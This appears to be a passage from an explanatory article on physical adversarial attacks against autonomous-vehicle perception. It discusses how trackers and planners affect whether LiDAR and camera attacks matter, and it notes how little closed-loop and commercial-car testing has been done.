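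Suppose a tracker confirms an object after three consecutive detections and drops it after ten consecutive misses. An attack that creates a phantom in half of the sweeps, independently each time, has a 51% chance of producing a confirmed object within one second (ten sweeps). Hiding a car that the tracker has already confirmed is harder. If the attack succeeds in 90% of sweeps, the chance of ten misses in a row is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. If it succeeds in half of them, the chance is 0.1%.

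If the attack starts before the tracker has confirmed the object, however, the attacker only has to prevent three detections in a row. The tracker has less than a 3% chance of confirming the object within three seconds if the attack succeeds on 90% of sweeps. A tracker's memory therefore does little to counter an attack that hides a pedestrian from 60 m onwards, as on the Livox Horizon in the road tests.

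Attack results on successive sweeps aren't independent. An adversarial object that works at 20 m probably works at 19 m, so its successes come in long runs. An average success rate doesn't show how long those runs are. An attack with a 50% success rate may work on every other sweep and never matter, or work for two seconds straight and then stop.

Waiting longer would filter out more phantoms but would also delay the response to real objects. A car at 50 km/h covers 4 m during three sweeps, which take 0.3 seconds, and 14 m during ten.

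### What the planner does with it

The planner predicts where each tracked object will go and chooses the car's path and speed. A phantom object on the pavement, or an undetected car in a lane the planner doesn't need, may not affect that choice. An attack on the detector has a physical effect only if it changes the path or speed at the wrong time.

A car travelling at 50 km/h needs 23 m to stop if it starts braking half a second after the tracker confirms a pedestrian ahead and slows at 6 m/s². If an attack hides the pedestrian until the car is 30 m away, the car still stops in time. If the tracker confirms the pedestrian only at 15 m, the car hits them at about 35 km/h. A benchmark that averages over all distances would count many sweeps in the first case as successful attacks, and every sweep within 15 m in the second case as a failed one.

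Ningfei Wang and others raised this objection in 2023 in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* They tested published attacks that hide stop signs from camera detectors in a simulation of the whole driving system, and none made the car run a stop sign. The attacks' designers had computed them for signs of unrealistic sizes in the image, without accounting for the car's motion or the software after the detector.

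The objection is serious for much of the evidence on 3D detectors, which comes from tests on separate sweeps from KITTI, nuScenes or Waymo. But it doesn't show that the rest of the system is a reliable defence. Wang and others designed an attack that accounted for the vehicle's motion and software, and it did cause traffic violations. The earlier attacks failed partly because nobody had optimised them for that outcome, much as classifier defences seemed to work before anyone had tested them with adaptive attacks.

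Other attacks are designed to disrupt the stages after detection. Yunhan Jia and others showed in 2020 that an attacker can mislead a camera-based tracker by fooling the detector in only a few frames, if the false box makes the tracker assign a wrong speed to the object. The error then lasts longer because the tracker relies on its past estimates. Khan and colleagues list attacks that shift an object's tracked position, slow tracking with many false boxes, or use ordinary objects near a vehicle to distort the prediction of its path. Such attacks can leave the label and even the box nearly correct.

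### Tests with the whole vehicle

Closed-loop tests, in which the car's reaction changes what its sensors record next, are the best way to settle the question, but they are rare for LiDAR attacks. In one such test, the small Autoware vehicle hit an inflatable car, though it had no neural 3D detector. The Apollo tests were not closed-loop because they only replayed recorded data.

The evidence from commercial cars concerns traffic-sign recognition rather than 3D object detection. In 2025, Ningfei Wang and others published tests of sign recognition in cars on sale to the public. Some attacks from the research literature worked every time against particular functions, but they didn't carry over reliably to other cars, and overall success rates were much lower than the original papers suggested. One likely reason is that many of these systems keep a sign in memory after detecting it, so an attack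 has to prevent the first detection. This supports the general point about trackers, but traffic signs don't move and the car doesn't need a 3D box for them. The tests provide little evidence about a robotaxi with several LiDARs.

Khan and colleagues' review of 48 studies published between 2019 and 2025 shows that the evidence is thin. Only 15 of the studies included physical tests, and fewer still covered different weather and lighting. Placing a printed sign in front of a camera counts as a physical test, even if no car is involved. Only seven studies investigated attacks on sensor fusion, and none examined attacks that degrade a sensor gradually over months.

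Khan and colleagues also identify a lack of defences that check whether the sensors agree. They list 16 of the 48 studies as proposing sensor fusion as a defence, but found no evidence in those papers that it would stop the attack in question. They selected only papers about attacks and related defences, so their review may understate the work on defences alone.

Khan and colleagues attribute the lack of system-level tests mainly to cost and access. A road test needs a closed track, a safety driver and an instrumented car, and manufacturers don't generally let outside researchers examine their fusion software. Simulators are cheaper, but Khan and colleagues say the common ones don't model the physics of an attack, such as the timing of laser pulses, beam spread or the way a camera sensor saturates.
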